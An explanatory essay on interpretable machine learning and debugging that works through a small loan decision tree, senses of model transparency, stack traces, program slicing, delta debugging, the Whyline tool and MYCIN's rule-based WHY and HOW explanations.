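# Explaining machine-learning decisions: decision trees, white-box models and why a list of steps may not say why

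## Decision trees, opaque models and four meanings of "why"

In machine learning, a computer derives a rule from past examples, so no programmer has to write it. Lenders use such rules to predict who will repay a loan, hospitals to estimate which patients are in danger, and courts to estimate who will offend again. The people affected often want to know why they got the result they did, and a branch of computer science usually called explainable AI or interpretable machine learning tries to tell them. Some models are short enough to fit on an index card, and anyone can follow every step, while others contain too many numbers for anyone to follow. A common view is that the short models need no explanation and only the long ones pose a problem, but this assumes that seeing every step of a computation is the same as knowing why it came out as it did.

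In supervised learning, the usual arrangement, a program receives a training set of past cases with recorded outcomes. Kirat, Tambou and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems*, use the example of loan applicants who either repay or default. Each input, such as an applicant's debt history or occupation, is a feature. The learning algorithm searches a family of possible rules for the one whose outputs differ least, on average, from the recorded outcomes. That rule is the model, and its output for a new applicant is a prediction. Before using the model, its makers normally try it on a test set of separate cases not used in training, because a rule that fits the training cases well can still predict new ones badly.

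### How a decision tree grows

A decision tree is a model that applies one test to the input at each branching point and gives a prediction at the leaf where the branch ends. An input's path is the sequence of tests applied to it from the first one, at the root, to its leaf. The first algorithm for learning such trees from data appeared in 1963, according to the history in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), and the methods still most widely used (CART, ID3 and its successor C4.5) date from the 1980s and early 1990s. They all build the tree from the top down. The program tries every available test on the training cases, keeps the one that separates the outcomes best, and repeats the search within each resulting group.

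A small invented example shows the arithmetic. A lender has records of ten past borrowers and knows two things about each.

| Stable job | Savings above 5,000 dollars | Borrowers | Repaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 2 | 2 |
| yes | no | 3 | 3 |
| no | yes | 1 | 1 |
| no | no | 4 | 0 |

To compare possible questions, the program measures how mixed a group is, often using the Gini impurity. This is the sum of p × (1 − p) over all outcomes, where p is the share of the group with each outcome. With two outcomes, it ranges from 0 when everyone has the same outcome to 0.5 when the group is evenly split. Six of the ten borrowers repaid, so their group scores 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48.

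Now the program tries the question "stable job?". All five borrowers who answer yes repaid, so their impurity is 0. Of the five who answer no, one repaid, so their impurity is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. Each group holds half of the borrowers, so the weighted impurity after the split is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.32 = 0.16. Splitting by savings instead gives a weighted impurity of 0.34. The three borrowers with savings all repaid, but of the other seven, three repaid and four did not, which gives that group an impurity of 0.49. The program therefore puts "stable job?" at the root. It makes the "yes" group a leaf labelled "grant", since everyone in it repaid. It then splits the "no" group by savings, which separates the remaining five perfectly, since the one with savings repaid and the four without did not.

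The finished tree classifies all ten borrowers correctly, but that result deserves some suspicion because one of the three leaves rests on a single person. scikit-learn's *Decision Trees*, a manual page for a widely used software library, warns that tree learners readily produce overly complex trees that fit the training data but fail on new cases, a problem called overfitting. The manual suggests a minimum of five training cases per leaf as a first setting. With that minimum, the borrower tree would stop after one split and refuse everyone without a stable job. Another remedy is pruning, in which the program grows the full tree, adds a fixed penalty for every leaf, and keeps the smaller tree with the lowest total of error and penalty.

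Choosing the best question at each point does not guarantee the best tree overall. Finding the best tree is an NP-complete problem, meaning that no one knows a method that stays fast as the problem grows, so practical programs choose one question at a time. *Literati* (2026), part of a growing body of work on globally optimal trees, reports that finding them has become tractable for shallow trees on data sets of moderate size.

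### Rule lists, ensembles and neural networks

The borrower tree can also be written as a rule list, an ordered series of if-then rules in which the first rule that applies decides the outcome. If the applicant has a stable job, grant the loan; otherwise, if savings exceed 5,000 dollars, grant it; otherwise, refuse it. Small trees and short rule lists are the standard examples of white-box models, whose rules or parameters a person can read and follow.

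An ensemble gives up some of this readability for accuracy. It combines the outputs of many models, usually trees, by voting or adding. Breiman (2001), one of the statisticians behind CART, describes forests of 50 or 100 trees, each grown on a slightly altered copy of the training data or with some random choice of features. Every tree classifies a new case, and the class with the most votes wins. On a standard letter-recognition task, the forest cut the error rate from a single tree's 12.4 percent to 3.4 percent. Breiman gives single trees an A+ for interpretability and forests an F. Each tree in a forest is as readable as any other tree, but someone who has read all 100 still has to work out why the majority voted as it did.

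Neural networks consist of simple units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a number, called a weight, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a function that acts roughly as a threshold. One neuron is enough for the ten borrowers. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, it computes 2 × job + 2 × savings − 1, and a result above zero means the loan is granted. An applicant with neither a job nor savings scores −1 and everyone else scores at least 1, so the neuron gives the same result as the tree in every case. Real networks arrange many neurons in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. Training starts with arbitrary weights and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the error on the training data.

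A large network is an opaque model even when its owner publishes every weight. A person could carry out each multiplication and arrive at the right verdict, but a neuron in the middle of the network takes in the outputs of other neurons, and its own output need not correspond to anything a loan officer has a word for. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, call this prediction opacity, meaning that people do not know which patterns in the world the learned function encodes. Belle (2019), in *The Quest for Interpretable and Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the computer code reveals very little about the logic a system has acquired over many rounds of training, in reply to the objection that every model is interpretable because anyone can read its code. Disclosure removes secrecy but not this kind of opacity. Rudin (2018),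 in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, uses the term "black box" both for functions too complicated for anyone to comprehend and for functions that a company keeps to itself.

### Three senses of transparency

Lipton (2016) argues in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that models do not divide neatly into white-box trees and opaque networks, because "transparent" can mean at least three things.

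The strictest is simulatability, which means that a person can take in the whole model at once and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation from input to prediction. The borrower tree easily meets this standard. But a tree with twenty levels of yes-or-no questions can have more than a million leaves, too many for anyone to hold in mind, even though any one applicant answers only twenty questions. Lipton therefore suggests that simulatability may come in two forms, one based on the size of the model and the other on the work needed for a single prediction. Lipton concludes that "neither linear models, rule-based systems, nor decision trees are intrinsically interpretable", and that a deep tree or an unwieldy rule list may be less transparent than a compact neural network. For example, most people would find the single neuron above easier to grasp than a list of a thousand rules.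 Researchers who want simulatable trees have to constrain them, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a comparison of such models, does so by capping the depth.

Lipton's second sense, decomposability, requires each part of the model to have an intuitive meaning. A branching point in a medical tree might read "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150", which a doctor understands without seeing the rest of the tree. The features must be meaningful too, so a tree that asks about "variable 17" isn't decomposable, however small it is. Even a part with a plain label can mislead. In a linear model, which adds up weighted features, the weight on vaccination may show a positive or a negative association with flu risk, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency.

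Algorithmic transparency, the third sense, concerns the training procedure. For linear models, mathematicians can prove that training ends in a unique solution, but deep networks have no such guarantee. Breiman trained a small network 100 times on simple data, changing only the random starting weights, and obtained 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error, each of which gave a different picture of the data. Stein and Raidl list three properties that make the learning process hard to understand even for designers with full access to it: this sensitivity to starting weights, sensitivity to the training data, and feedback within training. They suspect that some of the opacity is irreducible, because removing these properties would change how networks learn.

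Trees do less well on this third count than their reputation suggests. Each step of growing a tree is simple arithmetic, but when Breiman removed a random 2 to 3 percent of the training data, he could get a quite different tree with almost the same test error. Someone who fully understands the procedure may still wonder why the lender uses this tree instead of another that is about as accurate.

### Four questions about one refused loan

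Suppose the lender keeps the full borrower tree and refuses an applicant who has 2,000 dollars in savings and no stable job. Someone who asks "Why?" could be asking for four different things.

The applicant may want to know which steps ran. The program tested for a stable job and found none, tested for savings above 5,000 dollars and found less, and reached the leaf marked "refuse". This is a trace explanation, and for a tree it is complete and correct. But it also depends on the order of the tests. A tree that tested savings first and the job second would give every possible applicant the same decision. However, an applicant with both a job and enough savings would get the loan because of the job in one tree and because of the savings in the other. *Adaptive Multi-Branching for Shallow Decision Tree Induction* (2026) cites research by McTavish and colleagues on trees like these, which make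 all the same predictions through different steps.

A lawyer might instead ask which facts were enough to decide the outcome. For the refused applicant, having no job and low savings was enough, and nothing else on the application form could have changed the result. Here the list of steps matches the list of sufficient facts, but the two don't always match. An applicant with no job and 8,000 dollars in savings goes through both tests before getting a loan, although the savings alone were enough, because under this tree everyone with that much in savings gets one.

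Most applicants probably care more about what would have changed the verdict. A stable job would have changed it, and so would another 3,000 dollars and a little more in the bank. The path contains neither answer. Finding them requires looking at the branches the applicant did not take, which is easy in a tree with three leaves and laborious in one with thousands. A change can also alter the verdict without altering what the verdict is about. Lipton points out that borrowers can improve their debt ratio, one of the inputs to American credit scores, by asking for higher credit limits while spending the same amount. This raises their score without making them better able to repay.

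Finally, the applicant may accept all of this and ask why anyone should lend by such a rule. This is a request for a justification. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) adopts a definition in which a justification explains why a decision is good without necessarily describing how it was made. The tree does not contain a justification. Its makers could reply that all four past borrowers in the applicant's position defaulted, but the applicant could object that four is a small number. A lender also sees repayment only from people to whom it lent, so its records may under-represent some applicants, a distortion that Kirat and colleagues list as selection bias. And the line between refusal and approval for people without jobs depends on one borrower who happened to have savings.

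The philosopher Daniel Dennett, whom Miller cites, distinguishes two meanings of "why". "How come?" is about the process that led to something, and "what for?" is about its purpose. Planets are round because of physics, whereas people make ball bearings round so that they will roll. The "how come" answer for the savings test is that it reduced the impurity of a group of five borrowers to zero. That doesn't show whether the test serves the lender's purpose or whether that purpose is fair.

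People easily confuse the two questions. In the late 1970s Breiman studied delays in criminal trials and grew a large tree from Colorado court records to predict the time between arraignment and sentencing. One of its splits separated District N, where cases took longer, from the other districts. Breiman presented the tree to the assembled judges without commenting on that split, and on the way out heard one say to another, "I knew those guys in District N were dragging their feet." The split showed a difference in time, but it could not show whether the cause was slow judges, hard cases or a shortage of courtrooms. A slightly different sample of cases might also have produced a tree without that split.

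### What people expect of an answer

Miller surveyed more than 250 publications on explanation from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science and concluded that everyday why-questions are contrastive. People usually ask why one event happened instead of another that they had expected. Miller calls the event the fact and the unrealized alternative the foil, and whether an answer is good depends on the foil. For example, someone might ask why Elizabeth opened the door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if they expected her to leave it closed, but not if they expected her to turn on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain both actions.

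The refused applicant's foil can likewise vary. "Why was I refused and not accepted?" calls for both the missing job and the low savings. "Why was I refused when my brother, who is also out of work, got a loan?" calls for the savings alone. If the applicant got a loan last year but not this year, the reason may be a lost job, or the lender may have trained a new tree since then, which the path doesn't show. When the verdict can only be yes or no, the first question is very close to asking what would have changed the outcome. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) notes that contrastive and counterfactual explanations, which are often confused, blur together in such cases.

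Miller's second finding is that people expect an explanation to be selective. They seldom want every cause and are content with one or two, chosen to fit what they already know. A contrast makes the selection easier because, as *Explainable AI* (2017) argues, the explainer then needs to give only the difference between two cases, not a full account of either. For Miller, extracting a chain of causes and showing it to someone is therefore not yet explaining, though a capable listener may build an explanation from it. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) similarly compares the simplified models that researchers offer as explanations of complicated ones to a "do it yourself kit". On this account, a printed decision tree is excellent material for an explanation, but the reader still has to construct the explanation from it.

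Van Bouwel and Weber, whom Miller cites, hold instead that some why-questions have no foil, even an implicit one. People ask such questions out of curiosity about how a fact fits into the world, and a good answer follows the chain of causes without gaps. A regulator or an engineer checking a model may well be asking this kind of question, and for them the full path is the answer. Moreover, Miller's evidence is about how people explain everyday events to one another, so it is only a reasonable inference that applicants want the same from a lender's software.

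Rudin makes a different demand, that an explanation be faithful, meaning that it correctly describes what the model computed. Rudin therefore objects to fitting a second, simpler model to imitate an opaque one and presenting the imitation as an explanation. If the two models agree in 90 percent of cases, the explanation is wrong in the other 10 percent, and the reader cannot tell which cases those are. Even where they agree, the simpler model may rely on different features. Rudin also objects to explanations that leave out too much. A saliency map, for example, marks the parts of a picture that most influenced a network's label, but does not show how the network used them. For one photograph of a dog, the map for "Siberian husky" looked essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute". Rudin recommends using models that are interpretable from the start, which "provide their own explanations".

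The explanation people prefer may not be the one that faithfully describes how a decision was made. Silva, Freitas and Handschuh (2019), in *On the Semantic Interpretability of Artificial Intelligence Models*, cite a finding that people favor simple explanations over more probable ones, and Miller allows that an explainer who mainly wants to win trust might do better with a less likely but more convincing explanation. Lipton regards this as a danger. Admissions officers have attributed their choices to qualities such as "leadership" or "originality" when the pattern of decisions pointed to discrimination, and a program tuned to give satisfying explanations could learn to give similarly misleading ones.

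A selective explanation can still be faithful to the model, however. "With savings above 5,000 dollars you would have received the loan" leaves out half of the borrower tree but is exactly true of it, and anyone with access to the model can confirm it by entering the higher figure. But the lender usually chooses what to include. It could just as truthfully tell the applicant to find a stable job, and never mention the savings threshold, which rests on one past borrower.

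## A crashing program: what a stack trace shows and what it leaves out

When a program crashes, many programming languages print a list of steps called a stack trace. This list often leaves out the mistake that caused the crash, so programmers have spent decades building tools to find out why programs fail. A crash should be easier to explain than a refused loan, because people wrote every rule in the program and nobody wants to hide those rules from the person repairing it.

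### The calls still open at the crash

Most programs consist of functions, which are named pieces of code that can call one another. For each call, the computer sets aside a block of memory called a frame, which holds the call's variables and the place where the calling function should resume. Each new frame goes on top of the older ones, so programmers call the pile the call stack. When a function finishes, the computer discards its frame and returns to the caller.

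The following invented Python program reports the average temperature at a weather station. The station's sensor records 999 when it fails to take a reading, and the function `keep_valid` should leave those values out.

```
1   def keep_valid(readings):
2       return [r for r in readings if r > 100]
3
4   def average(values):
5       return sum(values) / len(values)
6
7   def report(readings):
8       count = len(readings)
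9       valid = keep_valid(readings)
10      print("Readings:", count)
11      print("Average:", average(valid))
12
13  report([18, 21, 19])
```

The programmer typed the wrong sign in line 2, so the filter keeps readings above 100 when it should keep those below. None of the day's three readings is above 100. The filter therefore returns an empty list, and in line 5 the program tries to divide a total of 0 by a count of 0. Python stops and prints something like this:

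```
line 13, in main program:  report([18, 21, 19])
line 11, in report:        print("Average:", average(valid))
line 5, in average:        return sum(values) / len(values)
ZeroDivisionError: division by zero
```

This is a stack trace, with one entry for each frame still on the stack. The manual for GDB, the GNU debugger, calls it a backtrace and defines it as "a summary of how your program got where it is". But the summary covers only unfinished calls, so it leaves out `keep_valid`, which had returned before `average` began. The trace ends at line 5, where the arithmetic is fine. A programmer who looked no further might change line 5 to return 0 for an empty list. The program would then stop crashing but report an average temperature of 0 degrees.

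A trace is still useful. Every entry is true of the run, and producing it takes almost no extra work because the computer already keeps the frames to know where to return. For *What Makes a Good Bug Report?*, Zimmermann, Premraj and colleagues (2010) surveyed developers and users of three large open-source projects. Most developers found stack traces helpful in a report, along with test cases and steps for reproducing the failure. Soltani, Hermans and Bäck (2020) interviewed 35 developers and surveyed 305, who also rated stack traces as highly important. The trace is often enough for the program's author. Division by zero in an average means the list was empty, and whoever wrote line 9 will probably remember where the list came from. But someone new to a program with thousands of functions may have no idea which finished call supplied the bad value.

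### Recording every step

One remedy is to keep a full execution log. Weiser (1984), in *Program Slicing*, defines such a log, under the name "state trajectory", as a list of every statement the program executes, each paired with the values of all variables just before it runs. For the weather program, a simplified log would look like this:

| Step | Line | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | `count` becomes 3 |
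| 2 | 2 | 18 is not above 100, so the filter drops it |
| 3 | 2 | 21 is not above 100, so the filter drops it |
| 4 | 2 | 19 is not above 100, so the filter drops it |
| 5 | 9 | `valid` becomes an empty list |
| 6 | 10 | the program prints "Readings: 3" |
| 7 | 5 | the program tries to divide 0 by 0 and stops |

Steps 2 to 4 now show the fault, but nothing marks them as wrong. At each of them, the computer did exactly what line 2 told it to do. To see the mistake, a reader has to know that the sensor uses 999 as an error code, and that number appears nowhere in the program or the log. If the program were instead meant to average the temperatures of overheating machines in a factory, the log would be identical, but line 2 would be right and the mistake would be in `average`, which doesn't handle a day when nothing overheats.

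Real logs are also enormous. In *Debugging Reinvented*, Ko and Myers recorded five Java programs in comparable detail. One was a compiler, which translates source code into a form a computer can run. It normally took two seconds to translate a 2,810-line file, but with recording on it took 17 seconds and produced 35 million events. Ko and Myers consider their kind of recording impractical for runs longer than a few minutes.

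### Keeping only what could matter

Weiser (1981), in an earlier paper also called *Program Slicing*, proposed a way to shorten the program itself. The programmer picks a statement and one or more variables, and a tool deletes the statements that cannot affect those variables' values at that point. The remaining program, called a slice, gives the chosen variables the same values as the original does, provided the original runs to its end.

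The tool works backwards from the list `values` in line 5. It finds the call in line 11 that supplied the list, then line 9, which set `valid`, and then the filter in line 2. It would also keep any test that decided whether one of these lines ran. It leaves out lines 8 and 10, which count the readings and print the count. The slice includes the filter that was missing from the stack trace.

Weiser found evidence that programmers already did something like this in their heads. Twenty-one experienced programmers each debugged three programs of 75 to 150 lines. They then looked at fragments of about ten statements, with the variable names changed, and rated how likely each was to have appeared in one of the programs. They recognized the slice that led to the bug almost half the time, about as often as they recognized blocks of adjacent lines and much more often than other scattered statements.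 Since the statements in a slice can be far apart in the program, the programmers had probably put them together while looking for the bug.

How much code a slice leaves out depends on the program. In one 380-line Fortran program, the slices averaged 100 lines. In a 15-line routine for multiplying matrices, almost all the slices contained every statement, because nearly everything in the routine affects the product. No tool can always find the shortest slice. Weiser showed that such a tool would have to determine whether any given piece of code ever finishes, which is impossible in general. Practical slicers therefore keep every statement that might affect the value being traced.

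A slice also shows what could affect a value, which may be more than what did affect it in a particular run. Zeller (2002), in *Isolating Cause-Effect Chains from Computer Programs*, gives the example of an instruction that multiplies x by y if some condition holds. The slice for x includes both y and the condition, but if x is already 0, neither affects the result.

### Changing something and running the program again

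Zeller's method, delta debugging, looks for causes by experiment. Zeller defines a cause as an earlier event without which the effect would not have occurred. A computer can test whether an event is a cause by removing it and running the program again.

The method needs one run that fails, a similar run that passes, and an automatic test that tells the two outcomes apart. It divides the difference between the runs into parts and applies some of them to the passing run. If half of the difference is enough to make the program fail, the search continues inside that half. If the altered program breaks in some unrelated way, the method tries smaller parts. It stops when removing any one of the remaining parts from the failing run, or adding it to the passing run, changes the outcome. When every test gives a clear pass or fail, this is close to a binary search, and a thousand differences need about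 ten tests.

Zeller tried the method on GCC, a widely used C compiler. Version 2.95.2 crashed on a short function but compiled an empty file, so the initial difference was the whole function. After 21 tests, which took about two seconds, the search had narrowed this difference to the characters "+1.0", and removing them stopped the crash. The search used the stack trace to recognise the failure, counting a run as the same failure only if it stopped at the same place with the same calls open. In *Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, Zeller applied delta debugging to a crash of the Mozilla web browser and cut 95 user actions to 3 and 896 lines of a web page to 1, in 139 test runs.

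Removing "+1.0" from the input avoids the crash but doesn't fix the compiler, so Zeller next looked at what those characters did inside GCC. A prototype called HOWCOME ran the compiler on two files that differed only in "+1.0", paused both runs at the same points, and compared the contents of their memory. Midway through, it found 871 differences. It copied some of the failing run's values into the passing run, let that run continue, and checked whether it crashed. After 44 such tests, one difference remained, an addition node in the tree that GCC builds to represent the code. Shortly before the crash there were 1,224 differences, and 15 tests reduced them to one pointer, which linked part of the tree back to itself. A function traversing the tree then followed this loop until the compiler crashed.

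A record of the failing run alone could not have established this chain. A complete log would contain the addition node and the loop, but also tens of thousands of other values that came before the crash. Calling any of these the cause means claiming that the crash would not have happened without it, which is a claim about a different run. Someone has to carry out that run. A reader who looks at line 2 of the weather program and thinks "with the other sign, the list would not be empty" does this mentally, which is feasible for a dozen lines of Python but not for a compiler.

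Finding the programming error still required human judgment. Zeller writes that a computer can determine a cause, but what counts as the fault depends on who is judging. Causally, removing "+1.0", avoiding the addition node and breaking the loop are equally good ways to prevent the crash. But a compiler should build an addition node for "+1.0", and a tree should never contain a loop, so the error had to lie between the creation of the node and the appearance of the loop. Further comparisons narrowed it to seven lines of code that rewrote (a + b) × c as a × c + b × c. These lines used the same stored c in both places when they should have made a copy, and the next version of GCC corrected this.

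The result also depends on which passing run the programmer supplies. The weather program does not crash on the readings 18, 21, 19 and 999, because the filter keeps the 999. If the programmer supplied that run, delta debugging would report that the program crashed because the input contained no 999. This is true, but the missing 999 is what Zeller calls "an accomplice, but not yet the scoundrel". The supposedly successful run also reports an average of 999 degrees. A stricter test would reject it and leave no passing run, since this program gets every day wrong. For programs that always fail, Zeller suggests looking for anomalies instead.

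### Asking about what is on the screen

Slicing requires a programmer to choose a variable, and delta debugging requires a run that works. Often the programmer has only a screen that looks wrong and a guess about which code is responsible. In the studies that Ko and Myers cite in *Extracting and Answering Why and Why Not Questions about Java Program Output*, developers' first guesses were wrong almost 90 percent of the time.

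The Whyline, a debugging tool, records a program as it runs and lets the user choose "why did" and "why didn't" questions about the output. For a "why did" question, it works backwards through the recorded events that led to the output, much as a slicer does. For a "why didn't" question, it finds the code that could have produced the missing event and shows what kept that code from running.

*Designing the Whyline* (Ko and Myers, 2004) describes the first version, which was for Alice, a simple system for making animated 3D worlds. One user building a Pac-Man game expected Pac-Man to shrink when a ghost touched him, and asked why he didn't. The answer showed that he had already eaten the big dot, which she had overlooked, and that her own code prevented shrinking after that. A stack trace would not have helped, because nothing had crashed, and a log of events has no entry for an event that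 never happened. Her question was contrastive in Miller's sense, and to ask it through the menu she had to state the foil, which was the shrinking she had expected.

Ko and Myers gave people 90 minutes to build such a game to six specifications. Five people had the Whyline, and four in an earlier study did not. Six of the debugging problems were the same in both groups, and the Whyline users diagnosed them 7.8 times faster on average. They also completed an average of 3.2 of the six tasks, compared with 2.25 for the others. However, the groups were very small, and Ko and Myers were still improving the tool between sessions.

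The first trial of a Java version used a 500-line painting program in which the code for one color read the wrong slider. Nine people, most of them novices, found the mistake in a median of 4 minutes with the Whyline. Eighteen experts in an earlier study took a median of 10 minutes without it. Some experts who tried the Whyline started by guessing at causes and looking for questions to test their guesses, while the novices simply asked why the line was blue.

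The most careful comparison is in *Finding Causes of Program Output with the Java Whyline* (2009). Ko and Myers assigned ten master's students in software engineering to the Whyline and ten to a breakpoint debugger, which pauses a program at lines the user selects. The interfaces were otherwise the same, and both groups had 30 minutes for each of two real bugs in ArgoUML, a 150,000-line design program. The first task was to remove a checkbox that did nothing. All ten Whyline users succeeded, but only three debugger users did. The second bug made a menu list only one of two classes that had the same name. Four Whyline users and no debugger users solved it. The participants did not know the code and could not edit it, so the advantage might be smaller in everyday work.

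Even the Whyline users who located the second bug needed considerable time to understand it. The program stored the class names in a set, which keeps only one copy of each name, so the second class with the same name was missing from the menu. Each step followed the code, and the result was a bug only because the menu should have listed every class. Ko and Myers acknowledge that the Whyline "has no special knowledge of the program's intended behavior".

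## MYCIN: explaining a diagnosis by replaying its rules

In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on serious infections. It asked about the patient and the laboratory results, worked out which bacteria might be responsible, and recommended antibiotics. A doctor could interrupt it by typing WHY or HOW, and it would show the rules it was using. Unlike the code that the Whyline replays, MYCIN's rules came from medical specialists, so one might expect a replay of them to include the medical reasons as well as the steps.

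### Rules, certainty factors and backward chaining

Each rule links a few conditions to a conclusion. In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues give the example of rule 009. If an organism is round and its gram stain is negative, there is strongly suggestive evidence, with a certainty factor of 0.8, that it is *Neisseria*. (The gram stain is a dye test that classes most bacteria as positive or negative.) According to *Details of the Consultation System*, a chapter on MYCIN's design, certainty factors range from −1 to +1 and express how strongly one should believe the conclusion if all the conditions definitely hold. When several rules address the same question, MYCIN combines their factors. In one consultation, a rule gave 0.8 in favor of an organism being able to grow with or without oxygen, another gave 0.2 against, and the result was 0.6.

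MYCIN mostly worked backward from a goal, such as finding out which organisms the treatment should cover, rather than forward from the known facts. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* calls this backward chaining. The program looked up the rules that could settle the goal. If a condition in one of these rules was unknown, finding it out became a new goal, and the search repeated. When MYCIN needed a fact that no rule could supply, it asked the doctor. Almost every question therefore came from a rule, and that rule belonged to a chain of goals leading back to the treatment.

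The explanation facility grew out of a debugging aid. Edward Shortliffe, one of MYCIN's designers, had added a command that displayed the rule behind the current question, written in LISP, the system's programming language. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* recounts that the team realized an English version would give doctors "a partial justification" of the question. MYCIN's rules were all built from a set of about 60 basic functions, so the team needed only one English template for each function, and the computer could then translate any rule, including new ones.

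### A consultation with WHY and HOW

Randall Davis, a member of the team, developed these commands as part of a companion program called TEIRESIAS. In *Explanation*, Davis (1980) prints a consultation in which MYCIN asks whether a culture contained a significant number of a certain organism. The doctor types WHY. TEIRESIAS first restates the question as it interprets it, as a request to know why the number of organisms is important. It then displays rule 054, separating the conditions that MYCIN has already established from those it still has to check. The doctor types WHY twice more and gets two more rules.

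| Rule | Already established | Still to find out | Conclusion | Certainty factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 054 | The collection method was sterile | Whether the organism is present in significant numbers, and whether the culture site is one that is not normally sterile | The organism is associated with significant disease | 0.9 |
| 021 | The specimen is less than seven days old | Whether the organism is associated with significant disease | The culture site is a site of infection | 1.0 |
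| 095 | The culture is from blood, the gram stain is positive, and the organism entered through the gut | Whether the abdomen or pelvis is a site of infection | Treatment should cover a family of bacteria called Enterobacteriaceae | 0.9 |

The conclusion of rule 054 is one of the conditions of rule 021, and the conclusion of rule 021 can supply what rule 095 requires. So each WHY moves up one level in the tree of goals, from the number of organisms to significant disease, then to the site of infection, and finally to the choice of organisms to treat.

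HOW goes down the tree. When the doctor asks how MYCIN is deciding which organisms to cover, TEIRESIAS lists three rules. MYCIN is using rule 095, has already used rule 162, and will try rule 115 later. The doctor can ask for details of either of the other two. MYCIN used rule 162 to conclude that treatment should cover *Bacteroides*, because the culture is from blood, the organism entered through the gut, and the patient has weakened defenses. Rule 115 would add a type of streptococcus, with a factor of only 0.2, if the patient turned out to have a brain abscess. If the doctor uses HOW to reach a fact the doctor supplied, such as a gram stain, the reply in Scott and colleagues' example is "You said so", with the number of the question.

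Like a stack trace, WHY lists only the rules still in progress. HOW also covers rules that MYCIN has finished with, so it is useful for finding mistakes in the medical rules. In another of Davis's examples, MYCIN named *Pseudomonas* as a possible cause of an infection, and the expert disagreed. TEIRESIAS showed that the rule responsible applied only because MYCIN had failed to determine the organism's general category. HOW then listed two rules that could have determined it and showed which of their conditions had not been met. The expert concluded that a rule was missing and began to enter one. The expert was right, because Davis had deleted a rule for the demonstration.

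### When a recap is an explanation

Davis states two assumptions behind this method. The first is that a recap of a program's actions can be an effective explanation if it has the right level of detail. If a chess program explained a move by saying it "picked the best choice", the player would learn nothing about how it chose. A list of the processor's electronic operations would be just as useless, because nobody could relate them to the game. Davis therefore made the use of one rule the smallest step that TEIRESIAS reports.

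The second assumption is that the observer has a framework for understanding the actions. For MYCIN, this was the tree of goals. Davis expected doctors to find it natural because the rules came from medical experts and followed ordinary if-then reasoning, but had not formally tested this. Davis thought replaying the steps of a diagnostic program built on Bayes' theorem, which calculates probabilities from statistics, would fail as an explanation at any level of detail because doctors do not usually reason that way.

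Neither assumption holds well for programs that mainly do arithmetic. Davis's example is a program that calculates the parameters of a complex electrical network. Repeating its calculations would reveal little of the reasoning and "would teach little physics", unless the reader could already tell what each number meant. The multiplications inside a large neural network pose the same problem.

TEIRESIAS could not replay every step MYCIN took. Some of the code for choosing drugs, including most of the code that limited the number of drugs and their side effects, was complicated LISP outside the rules. A doctor could therefore learn which rules MYCIN had used to identify a likely organism, but not fully how it had arrived at the prescription. Davis considered this the most serious gap of its kind. TEIRESIAS could also answer "why" in only one sense. It could not handle "Why did you ask about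 that instead of something else?" or "Why did you ask about that now?", although Davis regarded both as valid questions.

Davis ranked accuracy above ease of understanding and resisted the temptation to "dress things up just a bit" where MYCIN's behavior was unimpressive or obscure. He meant the explanations to be faithful in Rudin's sense, and for the parts of MYCIN that ran on rules, they largely were. The difficulties below arise even when every line of the replay is true.

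### How much detail to show

Some of MYCIN's steps are too obvious to mention, such as the rule that a gram-positive, rod-shaped organism belongs to the category of gram-positive rods. To let doctors skip such steps, Davis measured the information in a rule as −log(CF), where CF is its certainty factor. With natural logarithms, a factor of 1.0 gives 0, 0.9 gives about 0.105, and 0.2 gives about 1.61. Weaker rules therefore add more distance, and a rule that holds by definition adds none.

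The distances along a chain add up, so rules 054, 021 and 095 have a total distance of 0.105 + 0 + 0.105, or about 0.21. TEIRESIAS rescales distances so that the whole path from the question to the top of the tree measures 10, and in Davis's example these three rules cover about 4 of those units. A doctor who types "WHY 4" therefore gets one answer instead of three. The answer is that MYCIN needs the number of organisms to determine which ones the treatment should cover. If that skips too much, the doctor can type EXPLAIN to see the missing steps.

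The measure has an obvious weakness, since it treats any rule with a factor of 1.0 as containing no information. Rule 162, the advice to cover *Bacteroides* in certain patients, has that factor, yet it is hardly true by definition, and a medical student might learn a good deal from it. Rule 115, with a factor of 0.2, counts for more than seven times as much as the three rules in the chain combined. Davis admitted that certainty factors are not probabilities, that the measure had no formal basis, and that it ignored what the user already knew. The formula was mainly used to get more or less detail.

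*Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge* reports that users seldom added a number to WHY to adjust the explanation, and suggests that the program should decide when a summary is appropriate. The experimental system it describes used one scale for users' expertise and the complexity of each medical concept. When asked how an overactive parathyroid gland causes kidney stones, the system told a user rated 3 only that the gland raises calcium in the blood, which causes the stones. If the user asked for more detail, it added the breakdown of bone and the calcium in the urine. This is closer to what Miller later found people want from an explanation, but someone had to assign the ratings by hand.

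### What the rules leave out

No setting of the dial could produce information that was missing from the rules. Rule 050, for example, concerns gram-negative, rod-shaped organisms that can live with or without oxygen. If the patient caught the infection in the hospital, there is weak evidence (a factor of 0.2) that the organism is *Pseudomonas*. When MYCIN asks where the patient caught the infection, WHY displays this rule. Davis imagines a user then asking why such an organism in a hospital is likely to be *Pseudomonas*. The answer is that certain bacteria are very common in hospitals, but MYCIN had no record of that fact, so it could not answer even this first question. Davis points out that such questions could go on forever, since the user could next ask why those bacteria are common there.

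Rule 095 raises a similar question because it applies when the organism in the culture is gram-positive but recommends treating Enterobacteriaceae, which are gram-negative. Presumably its author knew that infections from the gut often involve several kinds of bacteria at once. The display doesn't give this reason, so a student might think the rule contains a typing error.

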